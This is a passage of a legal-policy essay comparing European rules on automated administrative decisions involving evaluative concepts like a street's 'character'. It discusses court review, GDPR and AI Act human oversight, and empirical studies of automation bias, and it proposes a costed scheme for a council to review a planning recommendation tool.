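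German law has some reason to draw the line where it does. A judge who reviews a decision in full can replace the program's reading of the concept, whereas much of that reading would stand under an assessment margin. But judges see only the cases that people bring. If the program rejects 1,000 dormer applications and 20 owners sue, the court can correct the reading in those 20 cases. The program's reading will stand in the other 980 unless the authority reopens them. An overly lenient program would face even fewer challenges, because applicants would be content and German neighbours can sue only over their own rights.

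Legislators can also easily change this limit, because a more specific statute can override § 35a and automate a discretionary decision, subject to the constitution. Ludwigs and Velling therefore describe the exclusion as a warning to legislators.

### Deciding the meaning in advance

Other legal systems use different tests, and none of those in the table fully reserves decisions about indeterminate concepts for a person who has looked at the case.

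| Legal system | When full automation is lawful | What happens to "character" |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, § 35a | A legal provision allows it, and there is no discretion or assessment margin | Software may apply it if the courts review it in full |
| Spain, Law 40/2015, article 41 | The authority has named the bodies responsible for the system | The article sets no limit |
| Catalonia, Law 26/2010, article 44 | The program can work from objective criteria and parameters | Software may apply it only if someone turns it into parameters |
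| France, decision 2018-765 DC | The authority set the rules beforehand and can explain how the system applied them | The authority has to fix the meaning first |
| Italy, Council of State, from 2019 | People can find out how the system works, and an official can reject its result | Software may apply it under human control |

Spain's article 41 is almost entirely about organisation. Before automating, the authority must say who is responsible for the specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control, and who answers for the decision if someone challenges it. Ponce Solé found published examples that left out the specifications.

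The Catalan rule looks much stricter, since character is not an objective parameter, but an authority that wants to automate can comply by replacing that standard with a number, such as "a quarter of the houses in the street". The rule then ensures that somebody chose the meaning beforehand, which is better than nobody choosing it, but not that this person had the power to choose it.

France's Constitutional Council accepted this kind of advance choice in June 2018, when it reviewed a new law on personal data. It upheld fully automated individual decisions because the algorithm would apply rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance. Under the law, the authority must disclose that it used an algorithm, may not use sensitive data such as health records for these decisions, and may not decide an appeal by algorithm alone. It must also be able to explain to the person affected,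 in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. From this last requirement, the Council concluded that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis of a decision if it can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

A language model usually stays the same between updates, so it does not revise its rules in that sense. It would probably still fail the French test, because a council that asks a model whether a dormer respects the street has not defined the criteria in advance and would struggle to explain in detail how the model reached its answer. Programmed rules pass more easily, even if their thresholds are arbitrary.

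The Italian Council of State changed its position within a year. The cases came from teachers whom a program had assigned to distant posts during a national hiring round. In April 2019 the court held that software cannot exercise discretion and that the authority must exercise it when designing the program. The program must give a definite answer for every possible case, however improbable. Waismann's argument about open texture implies that no drafter can do this for a word like "character". In December 2019, in judgment 8472, the same court saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion. It asked instead that people be able to know how the system works, that a person be able to confirm or reject its result, and that the system not discriminate.

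### Guidelines, settled practice and the Austrian bill

German commentators discuss a narrower version of the Estonian idea of using an internal guideline to settle in advance how discretion is exercised. Their version covers only cases where a single outcome would be lawful. Ludwigs and Velling accept automation in these cases if the other outcomes are ruled out for a general reason, such as a binding guideline, but not if they are ruled out by the circumstances of the individual case.

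In May 2025 the Greens, an opposition party in the German state of Hesse, proposed a similar exception for settled practice in their bill, *Gesetz zur Anwendung von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung* (Fraktion BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN). The bill would forbid full automation of discretionary decisions unless the authority's practice already bound it to one outcome in uniform cases. The reasoning is that equal treatment already requires the authority to follow such a practice, so automation removes no choice.

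This overlooks that a recommendation tool might have created the practice used to justify automation. Suppose officers accept such a tool's advice on ordinary front dormers for five years. Their decisions will be very uniform, and the authority could then argue that its practice is settled and remove the officers.

The bill is better on remedies. Anyone who receives a decision covered by the scheme would have a month to demand, free of charge, that a person decide again. The automated decision would then count as never issued, and the official would have to check the material that software had prepared as well as the result. When a high-risk system prepared the decision, the authority would have to give its main reasons for following or rejecting the recommendation. According to the explanatory notes, software that only sorts the documents for a benefits claim would not trigger this duty,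 but software that suggests the amount would, even if an official checks it. That distinction fits the English tool PlanAssist well, since it does both kinds of work.

Austria has the strictest starting position, because its current procedural law requires a person to approve each written decision. This rules out full automation, according to the notes to a government bill published by the Österreichisches Parlament. The bill would create a legal basis for full automation in a new § 18a, and the highest authority in each field would choose the suitable procedures by ordinance. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, wants a compulsory consultation before any such ordinance.

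*KI in der Verwaltung, Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, Verwaltungsstrafgesetz, Änderung* (Kneidinger and Lohninger, 2026) criticises the April draft on behalf of epicenter.works, a digital rights organisation. The draft required a procedure to be "suitable" and the authority to keep a "determining influence", but defined neither phrase. The test for delegating open terms to software therefore relied on open terms itself, and the executive would have decided what they meant. People could object to automated handling, but Kneidinger and Lohninger expect few to do so if human handling takes much longer.

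In its comments on the later government bill, epicenter.works repeats the complaint about ordinances. Parliament had not yet debated the bill in September 2026. The organisation's open letter to the constitutional committee, *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026), asked members for clear limits that autumn.

### When a recommendation counts as a decision

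All these tests apply to decisions that software issues without an official. An authority can avoid most of them by having an official sign the decision. Spain's article 41, for example, defines an automated act as one in which no public employee has directly intervened.

Under EU data protection law, an automated system's influence on a decision matters, as well as who formally makes it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. National law can authorise exceptions if it protects the person's rights. When an exception is based on a contract or the person's consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

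The Court of Justice extended this protection in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a low score for her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Without this ruling there would have been a gap in protection, because the lender hadn't calculated the score and so couldn't explain it, while SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the lender's decision.

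In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had reached a different result about a score used in sentencing. Ponce Solé reports that the court accepted the score because the judge had treated it as one factor among several and had still weighed them. The two rulings are compatible because both depend on how far the score determined the decision, which a signature does not show.

The same reasoning could apply to a planning recommendation that officers nearly always follow. The tool would not necessarily be unlawful, because a national law could authorise it with safeguards, but the council could no longer say that it had merely automated paperwork. But a court might treat the two cases differently, because SCHUFA's score described a person and a planning tool mainly assesses a roof. The GDPR also protects only natural persons, so a family could rely on article 22 but a development company with an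 identical dormer could not. And even if officers nearly always agreed with the tool, that alone would not prove that it strongly influenced their decisions.

In England, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and allows more such decisions than article 22 did. An officer who signs a draft without reading it would probably not count as meaningfully involved.

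### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The public body using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Only systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features normally need two people to confirm each result.

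The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for the uses listed in its Annex III. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The date matters less for a planning tool, because planning permission is not on the list. The list includes eligibility for essential public benefits, asylum claims and help for judges in applying the law, but no general category of administrative decisions. The annex does not support the suggestion in the notes to the Hessian bill that the Act treats areas such as major alterations to a building as high-risk.

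Ponce Solé criticises the Act for ignoring the difference between discretionary and other decisions, even within the high-risk group. He notes that, under its recitals, final judicial decisions should remain a human activity, and he would extend this to officials. An official who refuses a family a bedroom makes much the same kind of judgement as the judge who reviews the refusal, so it is hard to justify treating them differently by the task alone.

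The Act also sets no fixed standard of care. Oversight has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Ponce Solé suggests a formula for public authorities, adapted from the American judge Learned Hand:

*c ≥ p × D*

Here *c* is the cost of the care the authority takes, *p* the probability of harm and *D* its severity. If a system wrongly refuses 2 per cent of applications and each error costs a family €5,000, the authority should spend at least €100 on checking each application. The formula needs refining, because spending €100 is pointless if the check catches no errors. Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent.

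For an evaluative concept there is a deeper difficulty, because *p* already depends on the judgement that the oversight was supposed to protect.

### The reserve for humans, premise by premise

Ponce Solé would go further than any of these rules. He argues for a reserve for humans, under which software could support officials, but only people may take discretionary decisions unless a statute expressly provides otherwise and respects the right to good administration. He defines discretion to cover any decision in which the authority has room to apply political, technical, aesthetic or other non-legal criteria, including when it applies some indeterminate concepts with an evaluative element. This definition would close most of the German gap and almost certainly cover "character".

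An authority must consider a person's poverty, disability or misfortune where relevant, and Ponce Solé's first premise is that this requires empathy, the capacity to identify with another person. Machines do not fall ill, age or die, so he thinks they can only imitate empathy.

Part of this argument is a claim about ability, and that claim is now out of date. Suppose the family writes that their younger son has not slept through a night since his brother's ventilator arrived. A current language model can work out that the boys need separate rooms and explain why that bears on the application. The model may feel nothing, but an officer can also meet the duty to consider relevant factors without feeling anything. Ponce Solé himself mentions that about 1 per cent of people are psychopaths, and authorities do not test officials for empathy before letting them decide.

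The other part of the premise is that people may want to be understood by someone who could be in their position, however well a machine describes their needs. That is a good reason to let the family speak to an officer, but a weaker reason to require a human decision on every application, including those from people who would prefer a quick answer.

The second premise concerns abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which means guessing what would best account for what one sees. Ponce Solé opens his article with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than the handful of missiles on the screen, so a false alarm was the better explanation. Ponce Solé argues that rule-based systems only deduce and statistical systems only generalise from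 data, so neither can make this kind of inference.

This premise no longer holds. AI systems that repair software routinely guess at the cause of an error, test the guess and try another if it fails. It was a mistake to infer what a trained model can do from the statistical method used to train it. Ponce Solé, writing in 2023 and early 2024, expected no change in the short or medium term, but said he would reconsider if the technology developed. A model, like an officer, can still miss the right explanation in a strange case, but that is a question of reliability.

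The third premise is the duty of due care, which the Spanish courts derive from the right to good administration. An authority must gather the necessary information, give each relevant factor its proper weight, ignore irrelevant ones and state its reasons. It must also hear the people affected. Ponce Solé concludes that where the law requires a hearing, a person must weigh what was said, so the decision cannot be fully automatic even if it involves no discretion.

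He conflates two claims here. If he means that a machine cannot take in an argument, that is a question of ability, and current models can respond to a letter point by point. His related objection that statistical systems cannot give reasons is also partly out of date, since a language model can write as many reasons as it is asked for. However, *Cited but Not Consulted* found that those reasons may not be what produced the result. Better models or better tests might solve that problem too.

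If the claim is that a person with authority must listen, no improvement in the model would meet that requirement. The duty of care alone does not establish such a requirement. Ponce Solé comes closest to supporting it when he cites McCann, who argues that exercising discretion involves a moral commitment and that officials will be tempted to hide behind the machine's decision. That worry grows as systems improve, because officials can more easily say they had no reason to disagree.

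The last premise is precaution. Software errors can affect thousands of people at once and the technology is uncertain, so by default nothing should be automated until a statute allows it. The strength of this argument depends on the evidence. Kneidinger and Lohninger, for example, cite rates of invented or false content of 17 to 33 per cent in specialised legal tools, but the Stanford study behind those figures tested products that are now several generations old. A precautionary rule also has to be weighed against the losses caused by delay, such as those of a family that waits eight weeks for an easy approval.

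A statute is still required even if the systems become very reliable. Ponce Solé sums up this requirement as "No Automation Without Representation" and bases it on a clause of the Spanish constitution that requires the law to limit the use of computing to protect citizens' rights. He asks for a framework that sets the limits and procedure, rather than a separate statute for each system.

In passing, he compares the reserve to Spanish law's existing rule that keeps certain public powers for career civil servants, and this comparison may offer a firmer basis for it than empathy or abduction. An outside consultant might be just as clever, but a civil servant's status protects their impartiality and helps them resist pressure from politicians and lobbies. The law could likewise reserve the meaning of "character" for officials because of the position they hold and because they can answer for what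 they decide. A council would then need a human decision even if a tool reasoned better than its officers. The official could start with help but would have to make the judgement their own.

### How closely courts should look

When an automated decision reaches a judge, arithmetic errors are the easiest to prove. Ponce Solé reports that in December 2022 a Paris court annulled a pupil's assignment to a sixth-choice school because the method of calculating the points was wrong. An open legal term has no correct total to check the decision against, so much depends on how far the court trusts the authority.

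Ponce Solé argues that, for now, courts should not defer to authorities on automated decisions. Judges usually defer because an authority has more expertise or a democratic mandate. Neither reason automatically applies to software that few officials understand, and Spanish law has so far required few safeguards to make up for this. He therefore wants courts to review rigorously how the authority approved and used the system, without taking over the authority's policy choices. He also warns that judges can trust a machine too much or let computer experts decide the case for them. A 2022 Council of Europe study also identified a risk that courts without enough technical knowledge would defer even more than usual.

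Huergo Lora would apply the same degree of review whether or not the authority used AI. This is attractive because using a computer does not make a bad refusal worse. But applying the same standard can lead to less deference in practice when an authority relies on AI. English courts leave the weighing of planning considerations to the authority because it has exercised its planning judgement. If an officer adopted a draft without examining it, there is little judgement for the court to respect. The same would apply to a German panel that had an assessment margin because of its members' expertise but let a program do the marking. A judge can follow this principle without a special rule for AI, as long as the file shows who did the weighing.

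Ponce Solé gets at that evidence by dividing an automated decision into two linked procedures. The authority first approves the system, then uses it in a particular case. If the approval procedure never took place, he considers the individual decision void. If it did, the court should check whether the authority consulted the public, weighed the costs and benefits, and appointed people who were able to supervise the system. In its reasons for the individual decision, the authority should explain in ordinary language what part the system played and why the official accepted or rejected its suggestion.

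Time limits could make it difficult to challenge the approval of software. Suppose a Spanish council approves software for dormer applications in 2026, and a family first encounters it when their application is refused in 2029. If the approval was an ordinary administrative act, the period for challenging it ended long ago, and the family might need a separate procedure to reopen it. If it was a regulation, as Boix Palop argues, they could generally challenge its content when they challenge the refusal. Ponce Solé suggests a third approach, which treats the approval as a step in a procedure that ends only with the family's own decision. This approach seems fairest, because nobody can be expected to contest software years before applying for a dormer.

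### What the BOSCO judgment opens up

A challenge also requires information about the system. Spain's leading case concerns BOSCO, the program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, had found that BOSCO rejected people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the program's source code. A court refused the request in December 2021, in a judgment that Ponce Solé criticised at the time, and Civio lost its appeal.

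In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Civio. The government had argued that intellectual property and security justified keeping the code secret, and the judges rejected both arguments. They connected access to the code with democratic control, because citizens need a way to check that a program follows the law when it helps decide who receives a public benefit.

The remedy suits BOSCO because the statute sets fairly definite conditions, such as income and family size, which a programmer can compare with the code line by line. It would also help with the council's software that flags harmful dormers, since anyone could find the 25 per cent threshold and ask who chose it.

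Seeing the code would help much less with a language model. The code of a planning tool might show that it sends a model the drawings, the local policy and the question of whether the dormer respects the street. The interpretation of "respects" would come from the model, and even a complete copy of the model's billions of numerical settings would not state it in words. To apply the reasoning in BOSCO, a court would have to order disclosure of other things, such as the instructions given to the model, the documents supplied with them, the version used and any test results. It could also let the family's expert run the tool again with one detail changed. If replacing the polished statement from the developer next door with a plain one switched the recommendation from refusal to approval, the judge would learn more from that than from the code.

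## What continuous human review would have to do

A court can test a planning tool only when somebody sues, and then only on the file in front of it. For every other file, the safeguard is the people who work with the tool. Governments usually promise "human oversight", a phrase that covers two jobs. One is checking decisions, for example whether a refusal is lawful and relies on the right drawing. The other is checking the tool's interpretation of the standard, by asking whether the council still accepts what the tool treats as harm to "the character of the area" across hundreds of files. Continuous human review needs both, and an office can be very good at checking decisions while missing a bad interpretation.

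### A hundred sound decisions and a changed standard

Suppose a council decides 100 applications for ordinary front dormers a year and refuses 50. It adopts a recommendation tool, and the next year it refuses 20 out of 100 similar applications. A careful reviewer then checks whether a reasonable officer could have made each of the 100 decisions. The reviewer finds no errors, because ordinary front dormers lie in the halo of the concept, where approval and refusal can both be lawful. Yet the council has approved 30 dormers that it would have refused a year earlier, although nobody chose to be more lenient.

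The change may even be good, since 30 families have an extra bedroom. But the reviewer could not have detected it by asking that question, and would also have missed it if refusals had risen to 80 instead.

Checking individual decisions and checking a tool's overall leaning require different people and different material. An officer can spot a superseded drawing from a single file. To see that a tool leans towards approval, somebody has to compare many files, including some from before the tool arrived. That person also needs the authority to say that the council wants something else. A planning officer handling one application has neither the files nor the authority. The oversight duty in article 14 of the EU's AI Act is written mainly for the person watching a system's output, so it helps more with checking individual decisions.

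### What people do with advice

Checking decisions works only if officials notice when a recommendation is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias, in which people rely on a machine too much, with algorithm aversion, in which they ignore a machine even when it is more accurate than they are. Complex tasks and time pressure may increase automation bias, while having to answer to others seems to reduce it.

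People don't always trust a machine more than a human adviser. In experiments in the Netherlands, researchers showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and told them that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. Participants in the first two studies, 605 and 904 people, did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. But those in the second study were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction was attributed to an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. They did not find it in a third study, with 1,345 civil servants, and suggest that the recent childcare allowance scandal had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination.

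A planning office could easily overlook selective adherence. Its officers might overrule the tool in 5 per cent of cases overall but accept its refusals more readily for some applicants than for others.

The experiment closest to an office that uses a language model comes from Los Angeles. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations that help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside every question. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance, which let them control how many were right.

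| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 53–73% right | 57% |
| 80–93% right | 73% |
| 96–100% right | 76% |

Even poor suggestions helped on average. But wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by two thirds even though caseworkers mostly got those questions right by themselves.

Caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. On the hardest questions, those with a chatbot that was always right scored only 65 per cent, although they would have scored 100 per cent by copying it. People without a chatbot scored 22 per cent. Adding a person therefore does not always add a safeguard, since the human check here made the results much worse than the chatbot's own. However, the researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, and an officer who can open the policy manual should be better at telling good advice from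 bad.

Citations can persuade people of wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered cases with and without a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with it. Nearly five times as many answers changed for the better as for the worse. The physicians also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer. When they thought at least one did, they resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent when they thought none did. They also adopted correct advice more often, 77 per cent of the time compared with 34 per cent. Part of the difference may arise because physicians who already find an answer convincing read its sources more generously.

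PlanAssist's policy citations let an officer confirm in a minute that a policy exists and covers the house. They don't help with the contested dormer, because a refusal and an approval would cite the same paragraph on character.

### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks most rules on human oversight depend on something people cannot do. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

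More troublingly, Green argues that such a requirement can legitimise a flawed system. A councillor might plan to ask how often the tool gets dormers wrong, then drop the question on hearing that an officer reviews every assessment. When a bad decision comes to light, the council can blame the officer who signed it instead of the managers who bought the tool. So an ineffective check may be worse than no check, because without one the councillor might have refused to buy the tool.

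The main evidence on the other side comes from a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, where a fault made the software display some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. Green's paper also reports this finding. The staff had information about the family from the call and other records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. A planning officer would likewise need to have seen the street, not just the tool's summary, to have something to compare the recommendation with.

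How a system presents its advice also affects how well people review it. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested several ways of showing people a language model's analysis while they predicted incomes or reoffending. With one of them, participants' predictions matched wrong recommendations less often than those of people who saw no recommendations. So poor oversight is not inevitable, at least for questions with a right answer.

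Defenders of AI tools can also point to the mistakes officials make without them. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites estimates that 44 per cent of food stamp denials in the United States are incorrect, and that error rates in a federal workers' compensation system are between 20 and 40 per cent. A tool with weak oversight may well make fewer errors. But that is no reason to trust the oversight. A council that relies on this argument should publish the tool's accuracy instead of reassuring people with an officer's signature.

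Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm. The approval requirement is well suited to checking how a tool interprets "character", since usually nobody with authority has approved that interpretation. The evidence requirement is harder to meet, because a council can measure how many missed deadlines its officers catch, but not how many wrong interpretations of "character" they catch unless somebody already has the right one.

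### Has the official already decided?

Huergo Lora thinks it makes practically no legal difference whether an official uses a language model to write a decision. In his account, the official first chooses an outcome, in a personal process that outsiders cannot inspect. The text and its justification follow from that choice, so the official can leave them to a colleague or a model. A court then checks whether the justification fits the law. He compares this to a court that keeps two templates for a routine type of case, one for granting the request and one for refusing it. The judge decides by choosing between the templates, and the wording is predictable.

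Huergo Lora anticipates the objection that a model might contaminate how officials reach a decision. The law also regulates that process, which is why officials must step aside when they have a personal interest in the decision. He answers that the model is used only after the official has decided. That is a good answer for an officer who visits the street, decides to refuse the dormer and then asks for a draft. But PlanAssist prepares the recommendation and the reasons before the officer has formed a view, so his answer does not cover it and the objection applies.

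Schwartmann (2024), in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, warned the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia about the dangers of that order, including anchoring, in which people adjust too little from a given starting point and more readily recall whatever fits it. An official who starts from a finished proposal may fall back on it instead of doing the research and weighing the interests. The classic experiments on anchoring concern estimates of numbers, so they may not carry over fully to a yes-or-no decision about a roof. The physicians' answers are closer to that kind of judgement, and the advice led them to change correct answers to wrong ones.

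A model can also influence an official before there is a proposal. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* points to evidence that ministers use chatbots to structure their ideas. If an officer asks a chatbot what matters in a street of mixed roofs and then decides alone, the officer still makes the decision using considerations that came from the chatbot.

Huergo Lora compares officials who let the model choose to officials who toss a coin or favour the party with the more likeable lawyer. He argues that such a decision stands unless someone can prove a misuse of power, which almost never happens. He is probably right about what a court could prove. But a model, unlike a coin, can consistently favour one outcome. An office that tossed a coin over 100 contested dormers would approve about half, whereas a model that slightly favours approval would favour it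 in every street. Nobody could detect this from one file, so the court's difficulty is a reason for someone else to compare many files.

### What a random check can miss

Spot checks are the usual way to find out whether officers are catching mistakes, but a small one reveals little. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, and 50 are wrong in a way that anyone could prove, perhaps because the tool misread a height limit. If officers catch 20 of these, the council issues 30 wrong decisions, or 3 per cent of the total.

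An auditor now picks 50 of the 1,000 decisions at random. Each has a 97 per cent chance of being sound, so the chance that the auditor finds no error at all is about

*0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22*.

More than one audit in five would find no errors in the office's files. The auditor would have to check about 100 files for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would require checking over 500 files, more than half of all the decisions.

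The rate at which officers override the tool is no substitute. In the example it is 2 per cent, since officers overruled the tool 20 times. If a better tool made only 20 mistakes and officers caught them all, the rate would still be 2 per cent, but no wrong decisions would remain. Green also doubts that override rates are good evidence of oversight.

A council can learn more about provable errors by planting some. It could put 20 invented applications with known mistakes into the queue and count how many the officers catch. If they catch eight, their true catch rate is probably somewhere between 20 and 60 per cent. Even 60 per cent would embarrass a council that had promised that officers check everything.

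### Reviewing without an answer key

None of this works for an evaluative concept, because there are no agreed correct answers to check decisions against. If an auditor and an officer disagree about the fifth dormer in the street, the council learns only that they disagree, as people did before it had a tool.

The council can learn more by asking a second officer to judge the same application without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision. It also needs to know how often two officers disagree when neither has used the tool. Suppose that rate is 20 per cent for ordinary front dormers, and second officers judge 200 dormers that colleagues decided with the tool's help. Disagreement on 40 of them would be normal, but disagreement on 70 would mean the tool has probably moved decisions away from what officers would do alone.

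The direction of the disagreements also matters. Suppose there are only 40, but in 30 of them the first officer approved the dormer and the second would have refused it. The total looks normal, but if disagreements were equally likely in either direction, 30 or more of the 40 would be approvals by the first officer only about once in 900 times. If the council assigned the officers at random, the tool probably leans towards approval, and councillors can decide whether to accept that.

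*Experimental Evaluation of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Building Permit Review* (Díaz and Weintraub, 2026) describes a trial in Chile with a similar design. Six architects review the same 34 real applications for minor building works. For each application, three architects chosen at random use an AI platform and the other three do not. Assessors compare every report with a reference report, without knowing which ones had AI help. The researchers also measure how much the three architects in each group agree with one another. The trial is due to end in March 2027.

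The reference report serves as an answer key, which is reasonable for most building regulations but would not work for "character". Greater agreement among the architects who used AI is also ambiguous, since they may all have spotted a defect that tired reviewers miss, or they may all have accepted the platform's answer on a doubtful point. Comparing their shared findings with the findings of the architects who worked without AI would help to show which happened.

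Blind review can fail because an officer who has used the tool on 700 files may apply its reading to the next one even without seeing its output. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses a model of judges' behaviour to show that the way researchers assign cases to judges can make an experiment underestimate a tool's effect. In a planning office, low disagreement in the blind sample could mean that the tool matches the officers' own judgment or that they have learned its reading.

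Officers from a council without the tool would avoid this problem, but they would apply their own town's idea of character, and they will become scarce as PlanAssist spreads. The easiest precaution is for a council to measure how often officers disagree before it switches the tool on, because it can hardly make up for skipping this step later.

### A scheme and its price

An average English council decides about 720 small applications a year. Suppose 150 of them raise a real question about character or amenity. The scheme below concentrates on those 150, and its hours are rough, illustrative guesses.

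| Part of the scheme | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| View recorded before the recommendation | 72 cases, 30 minutes each | 36 |
| Blind second officer | 36 cases, 90 minutes each | 54 |
| Reasons written by the official | 150 cases, 10 minutes each | 25 |
| Published departure rates | Two short reports | 15 |
| Revision of the reading, with public comment | 120 hours every two years | 60 |
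| Expiry date and renewal | 40 hours every two years | 20 |
| Fresh human decision on request | 20 requests, 4 hours each | 80 |
| Total | | 290 |

In the sampled cases, the software should hide its recommendation until the officer has recorded a provisional view. It should choose these cases at random when the officer opens the file, so that nobody can prepare for them. Recording a view first won't stop the tool from changing it, as the physicians' experience suggests, but it makes the change visible. If officers switch from refusal to approval in 15 cases and never in the other direction, the council can tell that the tool is pushing them towards approval. The unaided views also keep the officers in practice and supply fresh decisions for retraining, which were essential in the toy model of lag.

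One council can't learn much from thirty-six blind reviews. With a disagreement rate of 20 per cent, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. If all fifteen trial councils did thirty-six reviews each and pooled their results, the margin would fall to about three points, though the pooled figure could hide a council where the tool worked badly. A council could also combine its own results over several years, provided the supplier hadn't replaced the model in that time.

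Officers should write their own short paragraph of reasons whether they accept the recommendation or depart from it, so that accepting isn't the easier choice. They might also fear being blamed for departing. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested this worry in survey experiments about judges and found that the public did not assign blame in the way it predicts, but an officer's manager might. The rule on reasons is also hard to enforce, because some officers will have a chatbot write the paragraph. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of several countries, found that public employees mostly take up ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini as individuals, not through their employers. A manager would soon notice if they asked these officers to explain a few decisions aloud.

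The council should publish its departure rates alongside how often officers' provisional views differ from the tool's recommendation. *From Text to Trust* used a similar baseline, counting how often people who had never seen the advice agreed with it. Suppose provisional views differ from the recommendation in 10 per cent of cases, but final decisions differ in only 3 per cent. The tool has then changed the outcome in about seven cases out of 100, which the departure rate alone would not show.

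Software can also help check the reading. Huergo Lora complains that an appeal compares one decision with the law and cannot show whether the authority treated similar cases differently. He proposes publishing anonymised decisions and analysing them in bulk to find the unstated reasons why an authority uses its margin differently in different cases. For dormers, this might reveal that the tool is stricter with white plastic than any policy requires.

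Every two years, the council would publish these findings, invite comments from residents and hold the vote suggested earlier on the tool's reading of fifty real dormers. Suppliers replace their models more often, so officers would also run the fifty dormers through each new version. If only one assessment changed, they could simply note it in the file, but if ten changed, they should not use the new version until councillors had considered it.

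An expiry date would make councillors consider whether to keep the tool, which would otherwise keep running if they did nothing. Unless the council voted to renew it, officers would go back to working without recommendations. The council can credibly let the tool lapse only if it still employs people who can do the work unaided, and that takes far more staff time than the 20 hours in the table.

In a fresh human decision, an officer who has seen neither the recommendation nor the first report would start again from the drawings. The Greens in Hesse proposed a similar right for people who receive automated decisions. A fresh decision would help a refused family and cost less than an appeal, but it would not help a neighbour once the council has granted permission. Objectors could instead ask, before the decision, for an officer to assess the application without the algorithm, though this would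 take more time and delay some applications. The blind sample partly makes up for neighbours' lack of a remedy because it includes approvals that nobody would have appealed.

### Delay and scarce staff

The 290 hours are about a sixth of one officer's working year. Whether that is a lot depends on how much time the tool saves. If it saved 2.9 hours on each application, as in the earlier illustration, the council would save about 2,090 hours a year and spend 14 per cent of them on review. If it saved half an hour, the council would save 360 hours and spend 80 per cent of them on review. In that case, the council would do better to keep the clerical functions and switch off the recommendations.

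Most of the scheme would not make applicants wait longer. Only the provisional view and the written reasons take time before the decision letter goes out, and the blind reviews and departure reports can be done afterwards. But the council can't easily revoke a permission if a later review finds that a second officer would have refused it. The council should at least tell a refused family if the second officer would have approved their dormer, since they could use this in an appeal.

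Delay is a much stronger objection in other fields. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* reports that in 2017, injured American veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on a disability appeal, and that an estimated 7 per cent died while waiting. Slowing those appeals even slightly would need a very good justification. Many questions in a benefits claim also have right answers, so planted errors and larger spot checks could provide much of the oversight needed there. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) concludes from a field experiment that public bodies should decide task by task where to use AI. They should decide how to review it in the same way.

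Staff shortages are a reason to use the tool, but also an objection to the review scheme. Huergo Lora describes public authorities as chronically short of staff and always late, with employees who spend much of their time on routine work, and thinks they cannot do without a useful technology. He also warns against repeating the experience of Spanish town planning, where accumulated procedural steps led to frequent annulments and to delays that made the plans useless. Review of AI could cause the same problems if a decision were valid only when every part of the review had been carried out. A family should not lose its permission because the council published a departure report late. Apart from the right to a fresh decision, these duties should bind the council as a whole, and an auditor or the councillors should enforce them.

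Officers can also lose the time for blind reviews without anyone deciding to cut it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* warns that rising expectations may absorb the gains in productivity, and advises employers to track workload and wellbeing as well as efficiency. If managers respond to faster assessments by giving each officer more files, officers will drop blind reviews first, because no applicant is waiting for them. The council would have to reserve time for these reviews before it raised anyone's caseload.

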